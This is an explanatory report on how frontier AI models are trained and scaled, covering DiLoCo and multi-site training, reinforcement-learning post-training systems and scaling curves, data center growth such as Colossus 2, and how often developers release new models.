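Charles and colleagues reported in 2025 that DiLoCo improves predictably as models, batches and training data grow. The Decoupled DiLoCo team observed the same in dense models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Text scores stayed within a point of ordinary training, while average image scores were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower. The image gap disappeared with much more training data. After training on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model had an image score of 58.8, compared with 58.7 for ordinary training.

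Some attempts have gone less well. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare prediction error and seldom test models after fine-tuning. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, that paper's version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training even in pretraining. After post-training, the team's own DiLoCo model scored higher than its ordinarily trained model on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4).

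The claim of resistance to hardware failures is based on simulations. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, training with eight learners kept 88% of capacity in useful work. Douillard compares this with 27% for ordinary training, but that baseline cannot continue with fewer chips after a failure. A baseline that can continue reached 58%. The simulated failure rate was also one per chip per year, about ten times the rate in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, so the advantage on a real cluster of 1.2 million chips would probably be smaller.

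#### The largest runs so far

In its largest test across distant sites, the team trained a model of 12 billion parameters with eight learners in four regions of the United States, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with ordinary data parallelism. The team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would reserve far more bandwidth.

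The largest DiLoCo-type model the team mentions is Covenant-72B, which independent participants trained over the internet in 2026. It has 72 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Llama 3 405B. The direct comparison with ordinary training that used the most compute involved the model trained on a trillion tokens. Training that model took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1,300 times less than Llama 3 405B. There is no public evidence yet that DiLoCo works for a frontier model.

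### Synchronous training across sites

Frontier developers have spread training runs across several sites using ordinary data parallelism. The replicas exchange gradients at every step, so the sites need much faster connections than they would with DiLoCo.

Google trained its first Gemini model this way. Lockwood's *multicluster training* explains that each replica ran on a group of 4,096 TPUs, and that Google spread the groups over several data centers. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distance between them are not known.

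The largest synchronous job with a published size is Meta's test on 98,304 GPUs, which needed several buildings, though these were close together. There is less public evidence about training across distant sites. Nvidia added support for training across several data centers to its software in 2025, and AIgazine reports that Nvidia used two such sites to train Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters.

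Developers use several sites mainly because one site may not have enough power or space. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) also cites construction times and permits. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed fibre contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a single 10-gigawatt run spread across data centers at 23 gas power plants, connected by 4,800 km of fibre. That is enough power for about 5 million GPUs at the per-GPU power draw of a GB300 rack. AIgazine puts the delay for synchronising the sites at about 220 milliseconds, which would be small compared with the 20-second steps in Meta's largest jobs. Epoch AI concludes that such a run is technically feasible, but nobody has reported one near that scale.

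## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of post-training. The model attempts tasks, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. During this stage, most of the cluster's chips produce text instead of calculating gradients as they do in pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on the reasoning model of the same name, states that the model's largest reinforcement-learning job used 4,864 chips, with 4,096 generating attempts and 768 training the model.

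### The training loop

One round of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. **Generating.** Many copies of the current model each produce attempts at a set of tasks. An attempt includes the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In software tasks, the model can also run commands and edit files in an isolated container, and it reads the results before it continues.
2. **Grading.** A program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on the code. Another model can judge qualities that are harder to check, such as helpfulness.
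3. **Training.** A separate group of chips, the trainer, calculates a gradient from the graded attempts and updates the parameters.
4. **Sending the parameters.** The generating machines receive the new version of the model and start on the next tasks.

A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

**advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group**

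Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and solves it four times. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Microsoft therefore makes 16 attempts at each problem first and keeps the problem only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed. It then generates a full group of 128 attempts for each problem it keeps.

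Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, but generation still takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Chips process all the tokens of a text at once in pretraining, but they have to generate tokens one at a time and read the parameters from memory again for each one, so memory speed limits generation more than arithmetic speed does. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that generation took up to 83% of the total time in reasoning tasks.

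### Waiting for the longest attempt

A synchronous system doesn't start training until every attempt in the batch is complete. Sheng and colleagues report that in some tasks, the longest 1% of attempts are at least ten times as long as the median. If a typical attempt takes two minutes and the longest takes 20, most of the chips do little work for most of the round.

Adding more chips does not solve this, because the tokens of each attempt must still be generated one after another. A chip also generates each token hardly any faster when it has only a few attempts left than when it is full. In Sheng and colleagues' measurements, generating the next token for fewer than eight attempts took nearly as long as for 64.

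If a developer discarded the longest attempts, which often belong to the hardest problems, the model would learn mostly from short answers.

### Asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, the generating machines keep working while the trainer updates the model. Finished attempts go into a buffer, and the trainer takes a batch as soon as enough have arrived. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) compares 16 open-source libraries that work this way. However, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes most large-scale implementations as still synchronous.

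The drawback is that some attempts come from an older version of the model than the one in training. Systems also need a way to handle attempts that are unfinished when new parameters arrive. Some switch to the new version in the middle of an attempt. They usually have to recalculate the keys and values for all the text so far, and different parts of the finished attempt come from different versions.

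*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan in which each attempt finishes on the model version that started it, while other machines begin new attempts with the latest version. As attempts on an old version finish, the system gathers the remaining ones on fewer machines and loads the latest version onto the rest. It moves the stored keys and values along with each attempt, so the new machine doesn't have to recalculate them.

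The team tested DORA on a model with 32 billion parameters:

| | 64 GPUs | 128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent only on generation, synchronous | 65% | 73% |
| The same with DORA | 12% | 24% |
| DORA's throughput relative to synchronous training | 1.65 times | 2.12 times |
| DORA's throughput relative to switching versions mid-attempt | 1.17 times | 1.11 times |

Most of the gain therefore comes from asynchronous training in general, and only a small part from DORA's way of handling unfinished attempts. In production, with 4,096 accelerators and a model of about 500 billion parameters, generation was 3.6 times as fast for mathematical reasoning and up to 6.2 times as fast for tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. Meituan reports that the whole process was two to four times as fast.

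The gain varies considerably between systems and tasks. *LoongSage* (2026) reports a speed-up of only 1.35 times over 100 steps, on a workload its developers chose because attempt lengths were very uneven.

Higher throughput doesn't guarantee faster learning. Laminar, a system from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, processed an average of 2.56 times as many tokens per second as a synchronous system, but its models learned only 1.59 to 1.77 times as fast. The other asynchronous systems tested also processed more tokens than the synchronous one, but their models learned more slowly.

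### Limiting the mismatch

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the age of the model version that generated an attempt. Microsoft sends new parameters to the generating machines every five training updates and discards any attempt from a version more than eight transfers (40 updates) old. Meituan compared a limit of one version with a limit of three. Both runs stayed close to synchronous training over 100 steps, but the run with the limit of three learned somewhat more slowly.

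Age limits can remove the wrong attempts, because attempts at hard problems take longer to generate and are older when they finish. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate* (2026) therefore separates the age an attempt gains during generation from the age it gains while waiting for the trainer. Its method counts the waiting time in full but adjusts the generation age according to how far the model has drifted in the meantime.

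The trainer also corrects for the difference between versions, using a ratio for each token:

**ratio = probability under the current model ÷ probability under the model that generated it**

If the older version gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current one gives it 0.30, the ratio is 1.5. The trainer multiplies the token's advantage by this ratio, but limits the ratio's effect so that old attempts don't push the model too far in one direction. With an upper limit of 1.2, for example, a token from a successful attempt stops influencing the update once its ratio passes 1.2.

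The generating machines and the trainer run different software, which can calculate slightly different probabilities even from identical parameters, and the ratio is sensitive to these small errors. In Microsoft's early runs, the differences sometimes built up until training collapsed. The company now uses the same 16-bit format for both and has the trainer send each token through the same experts that the generating machine used.

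### Spreading the work over several sites

The machines that generate attempts don't need results from each other, because each attempt is independent. They periodically need new parameters from the trainer, and they send back text, scores and some data about each token. A developer can therefore place them far from the trainer. The trainer still needs a fast network, but it made up only 16% of the chips in Microsoft's largest job.

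The parameters are the largest transfer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB in 16-bit format, and sending it over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 27 minutes. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observed in *SparseRL-Sync* that often more than 99% of the parameters stay the same between updates. Sending only the changed ones reduces the data about a hundredfold by their estimate, which would cut the transfer to about 16 seconds.

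*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes this sparsity to rounding, since most updates in reinforcement learning are too small to change a 16-bit number. Near 0.02, neighbouring values in the common BF16 format are about 0.00012 apart. If each training update moves a parameter by 0.000001, the trainer's more precise copy changes every time, but the 16-bit copy changes only about once in 120 updates. The paper also reports that exploiting this sparsity in a test over the public internet cut the data sent more than a hundredfold without affecting training.

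Developers have started to spread reinforcement learning across distant clusters. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* quotes Federico Cassano as saying that the reinforcement learning for Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor, ran on three and sometimes four clusters around the world. Fireworks supplied the system and sells such services, so it has an interest in the example. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a similar design, in which machines in several regions generate attempts for one central trainer, using a model at most one version behind the trainer's.

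Hardware failures also do less damage. When Sheng and colleagues shut down a generating machine during a test, the trainer kept working with attempts from the other machines, and generation returned to full speed after about four minutes. Microsoft's system sends an interrupted request to another copy of the model. A failure in the trainer can still stop the run, but the trainer is much smaller than a pretraining cluster.

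### How performance grows with computation

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips to find out how far this kind of training can improve a model. They compared methods on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems, and measured its pass rate on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

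**pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ computation)^B)**

The midpoint is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is. Take a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 4,000 | 40% |
| 16,000 | 52% |
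| 64,000 | 58% |
| 256,000 | 59% |

Up to 16,000 GPU-hours, each fourfold increase in computation adds 12 points. After that, the gains shrink quickly.

The team combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL and used it for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. ScaleRL's ceiling was 61%, with a margin of about two points between repeated runs.

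Some choices changed the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the method. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised it, although they slowed progress at first. Most other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. For example, continuous asynchronous generation reached about the same ceiling as a batch-by-batch method with less computation. It worked best when the trainer could get up to eight steps ahead.

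The study is large for published research but small by frontier developers' standards. Microsoft's largest job would use 100,000 GPU-hours in less than a day. In the study's two largest runs, the predictions extended to only 2 and 2.8 times the computation used to fit the curves, and most of the experiments were in mathematics. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found predictions reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

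Microsoft reports nearly log-linear gains over thousands of steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same number of points. The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. These gains could still level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that a log-linear formula and the S-curve both fitted its data very well, and that the plateau usually appears only late in training. The AIME score also has little room left to rise.

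Microsoft's curve does not isolate the effect of more computation on one model. During training in science and mathematics, the company replaced the base model with newer versions and raised the maximum length of an attempt from about 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts raise the ceiling, so some of the steady improvement probably came from these changes.

### Its share of training computation

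According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, an early 2025 reasoning model, or 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased its computation for reinforcement learning more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These increases don't show how close reinforcement learning has come to pretraining in the amount of computation used.

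Microsoft pretrained its base model, which has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion per token, on about 8,000 GB200 chips at one site. The company lost 51 hours to interruptions and slowdowns, which it says was 10% of the total time, so the run took about three weeks and 4 million GPU-hours. Its largest reinforcement-learning job, on 4,864 chips, would have to run for about five weeks to use as many GPU-hours as pretraining did.

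A share of GPU-hours also overstates the share of FLOP, because chips do much less arithmetic per hour when they generate text.

### Several releases from one base model

Pretraining produces a usable base model only near the end of a long run. Reinforcement learning starts from a working model and improves it step by step, so a developer can pause training to test and release a version, then continue with new tasks or better graders.

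Different teams can also work in parallel. Microsoft trained three specialist models from the same base model, one for science and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It trained a single model on selected attempts from all three, then gave that model a short round of reinforcement learning.

Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, describes a similar division of labour in an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. He says that perhaps half of the teams working on particular skills get their improvements into one release, and the others catch up in the next. He also says that work cycles range from months to days and are shortest in post-training.

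A better base model is still worth waiting for. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best score, using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation, and had a much higher performance ceiling. Developers can also carry over progress from earlier reinforcement learning to a new base model. Microsoft collects about a million successful attempts from the later stages of a run, trains the new base model to imitate them, and continues reinforcement learning from there.

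## How fast clusters are built and what they are used for

To pretrain a larger base model without a longer run, a developer needs more chips or faster ones. Epoch AI tracks how quickly they arrive, using several growth rates that measure different things:

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest site, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
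| Power capacity of the largest site, since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Capacity sold worldwide each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Capacity installed worldwide, since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Training FLOP of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |

The seven-month figure for the largest site comes from Cottier (2026), *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*. The ten-month figure for its power comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the rates for quarterly sales and training come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

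Quarterly sales measure additions to the installed total, which will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. The total has grown faster since 2022 because sales rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

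The world's installed AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The largest site then held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the total. The size of the largest site is therefore a poor guide to the world's supply of chips, but it matters to a developer who wants to train one model in one place.

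The capacity of the largest site grows by a factor of 3.3 a year and its power by a factor of 2.3. Capacity grows faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The ratio implies an improvement of about 40% a year, which matches the hardware efficiency figure in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Capacity also depends on the type of chip. Computing hardware has 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power at Amazon's campus in Indiana and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, but Epoch AI puts Abilene's computing capacity a quarter higher.

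### Why training runs grow faster than clusters

Epoch AI has split the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times |
| Product of the three | 3.65 times |
| Training FLOP, measured directly | 4.17 times |

The product is about an eighth lower than the direct measurement. Epoch AI does not know all three factors for every model, so each trend comes from a different set of models. When it used only models with complete data and multiplied each model's factors before estimating the trend, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which agrees well with the direct measurement.

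Rising utilisation is not needed to explain the gap, because the gap does not appear in the models with complete data. Utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, which would raise the product from 3.65 to 4.0. Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small and the effect weak.

The fivefold rate in the first table is for a different set of models, the five largest language models at any time since 2020. Its 90% interval is four to six, so the two results are compatible.

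The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 2.4 times a year through more and faster chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* compares this with 2.3 times a year for the world's stock of Nvidia chips. The largest runs have therefore used a fairly constant share of the available hardware, and most of the further growth in their total training compute has come from running longer.

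Run length cannot keep growing at this rate. Suppose a developer wants to do as much training as possible by a fixed date and has to use the cluster it starts with. An early start gives it more time but a smaller cluster. If the computing power it can get grows by a factor *g* each year, a run of *T* years performs an amount of work proportional to:

**T ÷ g^T**

This is largest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. For *g* = 2.4, the best length is about 14 months. If better training methods also double the value of each FLOP every year, *g* is 4.8 and the best length falls below eight months.

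Epoch AI considers training runs of more than a year unlikely. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, the largest runs would grow about 14-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold at the rate since 2020. Epoch AI suggests this slowdown could come after 2027, unless developers build clusters faster or spread their runs over more sites.

### Colossus

Elon Musk's company xAI built the first Colossus cluster in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX has since taken over xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by measuredai, reports that the company took 122 days in 2024 to install 100,000 H100s in the factory. The company says doubling that number took another 92 days, a figure Heffernan repeats in *SpaceX*, but Epoch AI's dates for the two milestones are five and a half months apart.

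For Colossus 2, a few kilometres away, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates capacity, power and cost at each stage. The table combines those figures with Epoch AI's dates for Colossus 1 and its latest count for Colossus 2:

| Date | Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | – | – |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | – | – |
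| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | – |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still gave 946 MW, which corresponds to about 1.11 million H100-equivalents. The later figure is a revised estimate, so the additional chips may have already been running for some time before the revision.

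Colossus 2 is close to the trend of doubling every seven months, which would give about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026. The record may grow more slowly after that. The largest site in Epoch AI's June 2026 list of future data centers was Meta's Hyperion, which was expected to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, while continuing the trend would require about 5.2 million by then.

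#### Musk's figures and Epoch AI's

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt (1,000 MW) and would reach 1.5 gigawatts by April. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* put the number of chips at about 550,000. But Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images found cooling equipment for only 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. SpaceX's filing for its stock offering describes the first cluster at the site as about 110,000 GB200 chips drawing 210 MW. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 came close to a gigawatt in June and will reach 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027.

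Musk's figures for Colossus 1 are better supported. In September 2026, he listed 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. The H200 is as fast as the H100 and a GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the total is 276,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives the same number.

In September, Musk counted 550,000 chips at Colossus 2, or about 1.39 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate at the time corresponds to 440,000 chips, exactly one block of 110,000 fewer. SpaceXAI installs chips in blocks of this size because that is how many fibre-optic cables fit into a central switch, as Musk explained in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Climbs Premarket As Musk Teases 3 Nvidia Chip Waves*.

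Musk also expected 220,000 more chips within a week, another 220,000 in November and possibly 220,000 more in late December. On that schedule, Colossus 2 would have had 990,000 chips by the end of November, about 70% more capacity than Epoch AI's estimate. Musk and Epoch AI may be counting different buildings. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that the year-end total of about 1.2 million chips includes about 420,000 at two new sites in Southaven, Mississippi. Without these sites, Musk's plan comes to about 1.95 million H100-equivalents, slightly above Epoch AI's projection of 1.82 million for February.

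Epoch AI's power estimates can also be checked against SpaceX's quarterly report. Heffernan cites the report's figure of 1.4 gigawatts for the company's installed AI chips at the end of June 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the two Colossus sites total 1.29 gigawatts, 8% less. That difference is well within Epoch AI's margin of error, since it expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

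SpaceXAI trains its Grok models on only part of this capacity. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1 since May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* explains that the site's mix of chip generations makes it inefficient for training Grok, so Anthropic uses it for inference. Anthropic and Cursor also use Colossus 2.

### What sets the pace

#### Construction

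Epoch AI estimates that a data center with a gigawatt of power takes about 2.1 years to build. It counts from when satellite images or permits show that work has begun to when the whole facility, including cooling, can draw a gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

Colossus 2 was one of the faster builds. Its first chips started work less than eight months after land clearing began in February 2025, and the site passed a gigawatt, including cooling, within 16 months. The project saved time by using an existing building. For a new building, Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after the roof is on to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network.

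Large sites also open in stages. A developer can start using the first building while work continues on the others, so a site that takes two years to build can provide some chips before construction ends.

#### Power

The local grid in Memphis could not supply the Colossus 2 cluster. 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* reports that xAI bought a closed power station across the state line in Mississippi and was running seven gas turbines of 35 MW each in January 2026. Together they could produce 245 MW, about what the first block of chips needed. Batteries evened out sudden changes in demand.

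Building a private power supply avoids the wait for a grid connection, but the civil rights organisation NAACP has sued the company, alleging that it installed 57 turbines in Southaven without the required permits. ServerNews reports that a court has refused to dismiss the case. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has promised to remove the unpermitted turbines over a year, as its 1.2-gigawatt power plant comes into operation.

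Tom's Hardware considers power a bigger obstacle than the supply of chips, at least for SpaceXAI. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, most of them in the United States, could together draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

#### Chips and money

Chip supply limits how fast clusters can be built, but output can rise quickly when a new chip replaces an older one. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The combined computing capacity of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones are also faster. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage would limit deliveries even if the processors were ready.

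In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that money seemed less likely to stop construction in the near term. But it also expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing or reserves.

#### New chip generations

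Nvidia brings out new chips about once a year, so a site that takes two years to build may open with chips that were not on sale when construction began. Since 2023, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by an average of about 49% a year. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

A developer that waits a year for better chips loses a year of computation. If a dollar spent today buys one unit of computation per year and a dollar spent next year buys 1.49, the later purchase does not catch up in total computation until about three years from now. A company that replaces its models every few months can rarely wait that long.

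### How a developer divides its chips

Final training runs compete for chips with experiments and with inference for users. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments.

The final training run of a model can be a small share of a developer's spending on computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, including both experiments and final runs. It puts the training cost of GPT-4.5, the company's largest model at the time, at roughly $200 million in one place and slightly below $500 million in another, or between 4% and 10% of the $5 billion. All of these figures are uncertain because they rely partly on press reports about OpenAI's projected spending.

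Experiments take so much compute because a mistake in a long run is expensive. Developers use smaller runs to compare training methods before they commit thousands of chips for months. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a lab wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it starts a run that large. Grok 4 may show what happens when a lab scales up without the right algorithm. Its training run was the largest known, but Transformer notes that reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI tried to make up for weaker algorithms by spending more money.

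Inference leaves less computing capacity for large training runs. Transformer cites an estimate that inference used 44% of OpenAI's capacity in early 2025. That would have left about 280,000 GPUs for everything else, and a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them.

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a developer always spends the same share of its capacity on its largest training run, fourfold growth allows a run 100 times as large every 3.3 years. In a similar calculation for *Transformer*, Josh You thought a hundredfold increase every two years was unrealistic because it requires tenfold growth each year, but that one every three years might be feasible.

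### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Each new whole-number version of GPT used to take about 100 times as much training computation as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

The main reason was a change in post-training. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much computation on pretraining as on post-training. Then reinforcement learning for reasoning made extra post-training much more valuable. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a model trained with these methods could match an older one after a tenth as much pretraining. In its example, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

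OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on training tasks, and each change to the methods needs testing. OpenAI also didn't have enough suitable training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better at coding, and customers had expected GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model with more post-training was quicker to finish.

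Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, once experiments are included. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

The saving was also temporary. When post-training takes 1% as much computation as pretraining, tripling it adds only 2% to the total. After four triplings, post-training takes 81% as much as pretraining, and another tripling nearly doubles the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training computation was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining computation to matching it in eight months. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training computation than GPT-4.5.

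OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there appears to be no public estimate of the computation used to train it or any other closed model from 2026. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from 2025. A year of fivefold growth would have raised the record from 5 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Either developers have trained models with that much computation without disclosing it, or the growth of the largest runs has slowed.

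A lack of hardware would no longer explain a slowdown. All of Colossus 2, as it stood in June 2026, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic. Developers may instead have found better uses for their chips. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training computation as GPT-4, although the largest runs grew much faster.

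## How often frontier models are replaced

Developers release new models far more often than they complete large pretraining runs, because many releases reuse a base model that already exists. A new name or version number can stand for several different changes:

| Release | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Pretrains a new set of parameters | Meta's Llama 3 405B |
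| New post-training | Trains an existing base model further | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
| Smaller or cheaper version | Offers a model that costs less to run | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna |
| New settings or price | Sells the same model on different terms | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 |

These changes require very different amounts of compute. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek needed less than 4% of the GPU-hours it had already used for pretraining. A smaller model may need its own pretraining run, but that run takes only a tenth as many FLOP if the model has a tenth as many active parameters and trains on the same amount of text. New settings need little or no training. For example, according to TecAdmin (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

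Developers often release several sizes at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheaper Luna. Users can also choose how long a model reasons before it answers. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* lists five levels for OpenAI's standard and pro models, from no reasoning to extra high. The higher levels give better answers but use more tokens and take longer.

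One launch can combine several changes, and developers of closed models rarely disclose which. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, priced about 40% below its predecessor, according to Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*. The price alone doesn't show whether Anthropic trained a new base model or found a cheaper way to run an old one.

### The base models behind GPT-5

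Outsiders can easily misjudge how often frontier models are replaced. *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026) called GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first newly trained base model since GPT-4.5. On this account, all earlier GPT-5 versions shared a base model and differed only in post-training.

Measurements that OpenAI published in November 2026 conflict with this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity of the company's base models, a measure of their average error in predicting unseen text. Versions that share an unchanged base should have the same value. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the value hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but began to improve with GPT-5.3. OpenAI therefore probably changed its pretraining before GPT-5.5, either by training a new base or by continuing to pretrain the old one.

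The evidence has weaknesses. OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the shape of the curve. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, so GPT-4's value may not be comparable with later ones. But that change came well before GPT-5.2, so it wouldn't explain the improvement in GPT-5.3.

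GPT-5.5 may still have had an entirely new base. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

### The stages of a cycle

A new base model goes through experiments, pretraining, post-training, testing and release. Developers publish few dates for these stages, so the known durations come from different models:

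| Stage | Model | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Research and experiments | GPT-5.5 | Two years |
| Pretraining | GPT-4 (leaked) | 90 to 100 days |
| Pretraining | Llama 3 405B | About two months |
| Pretraining | Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 | About three weeks |
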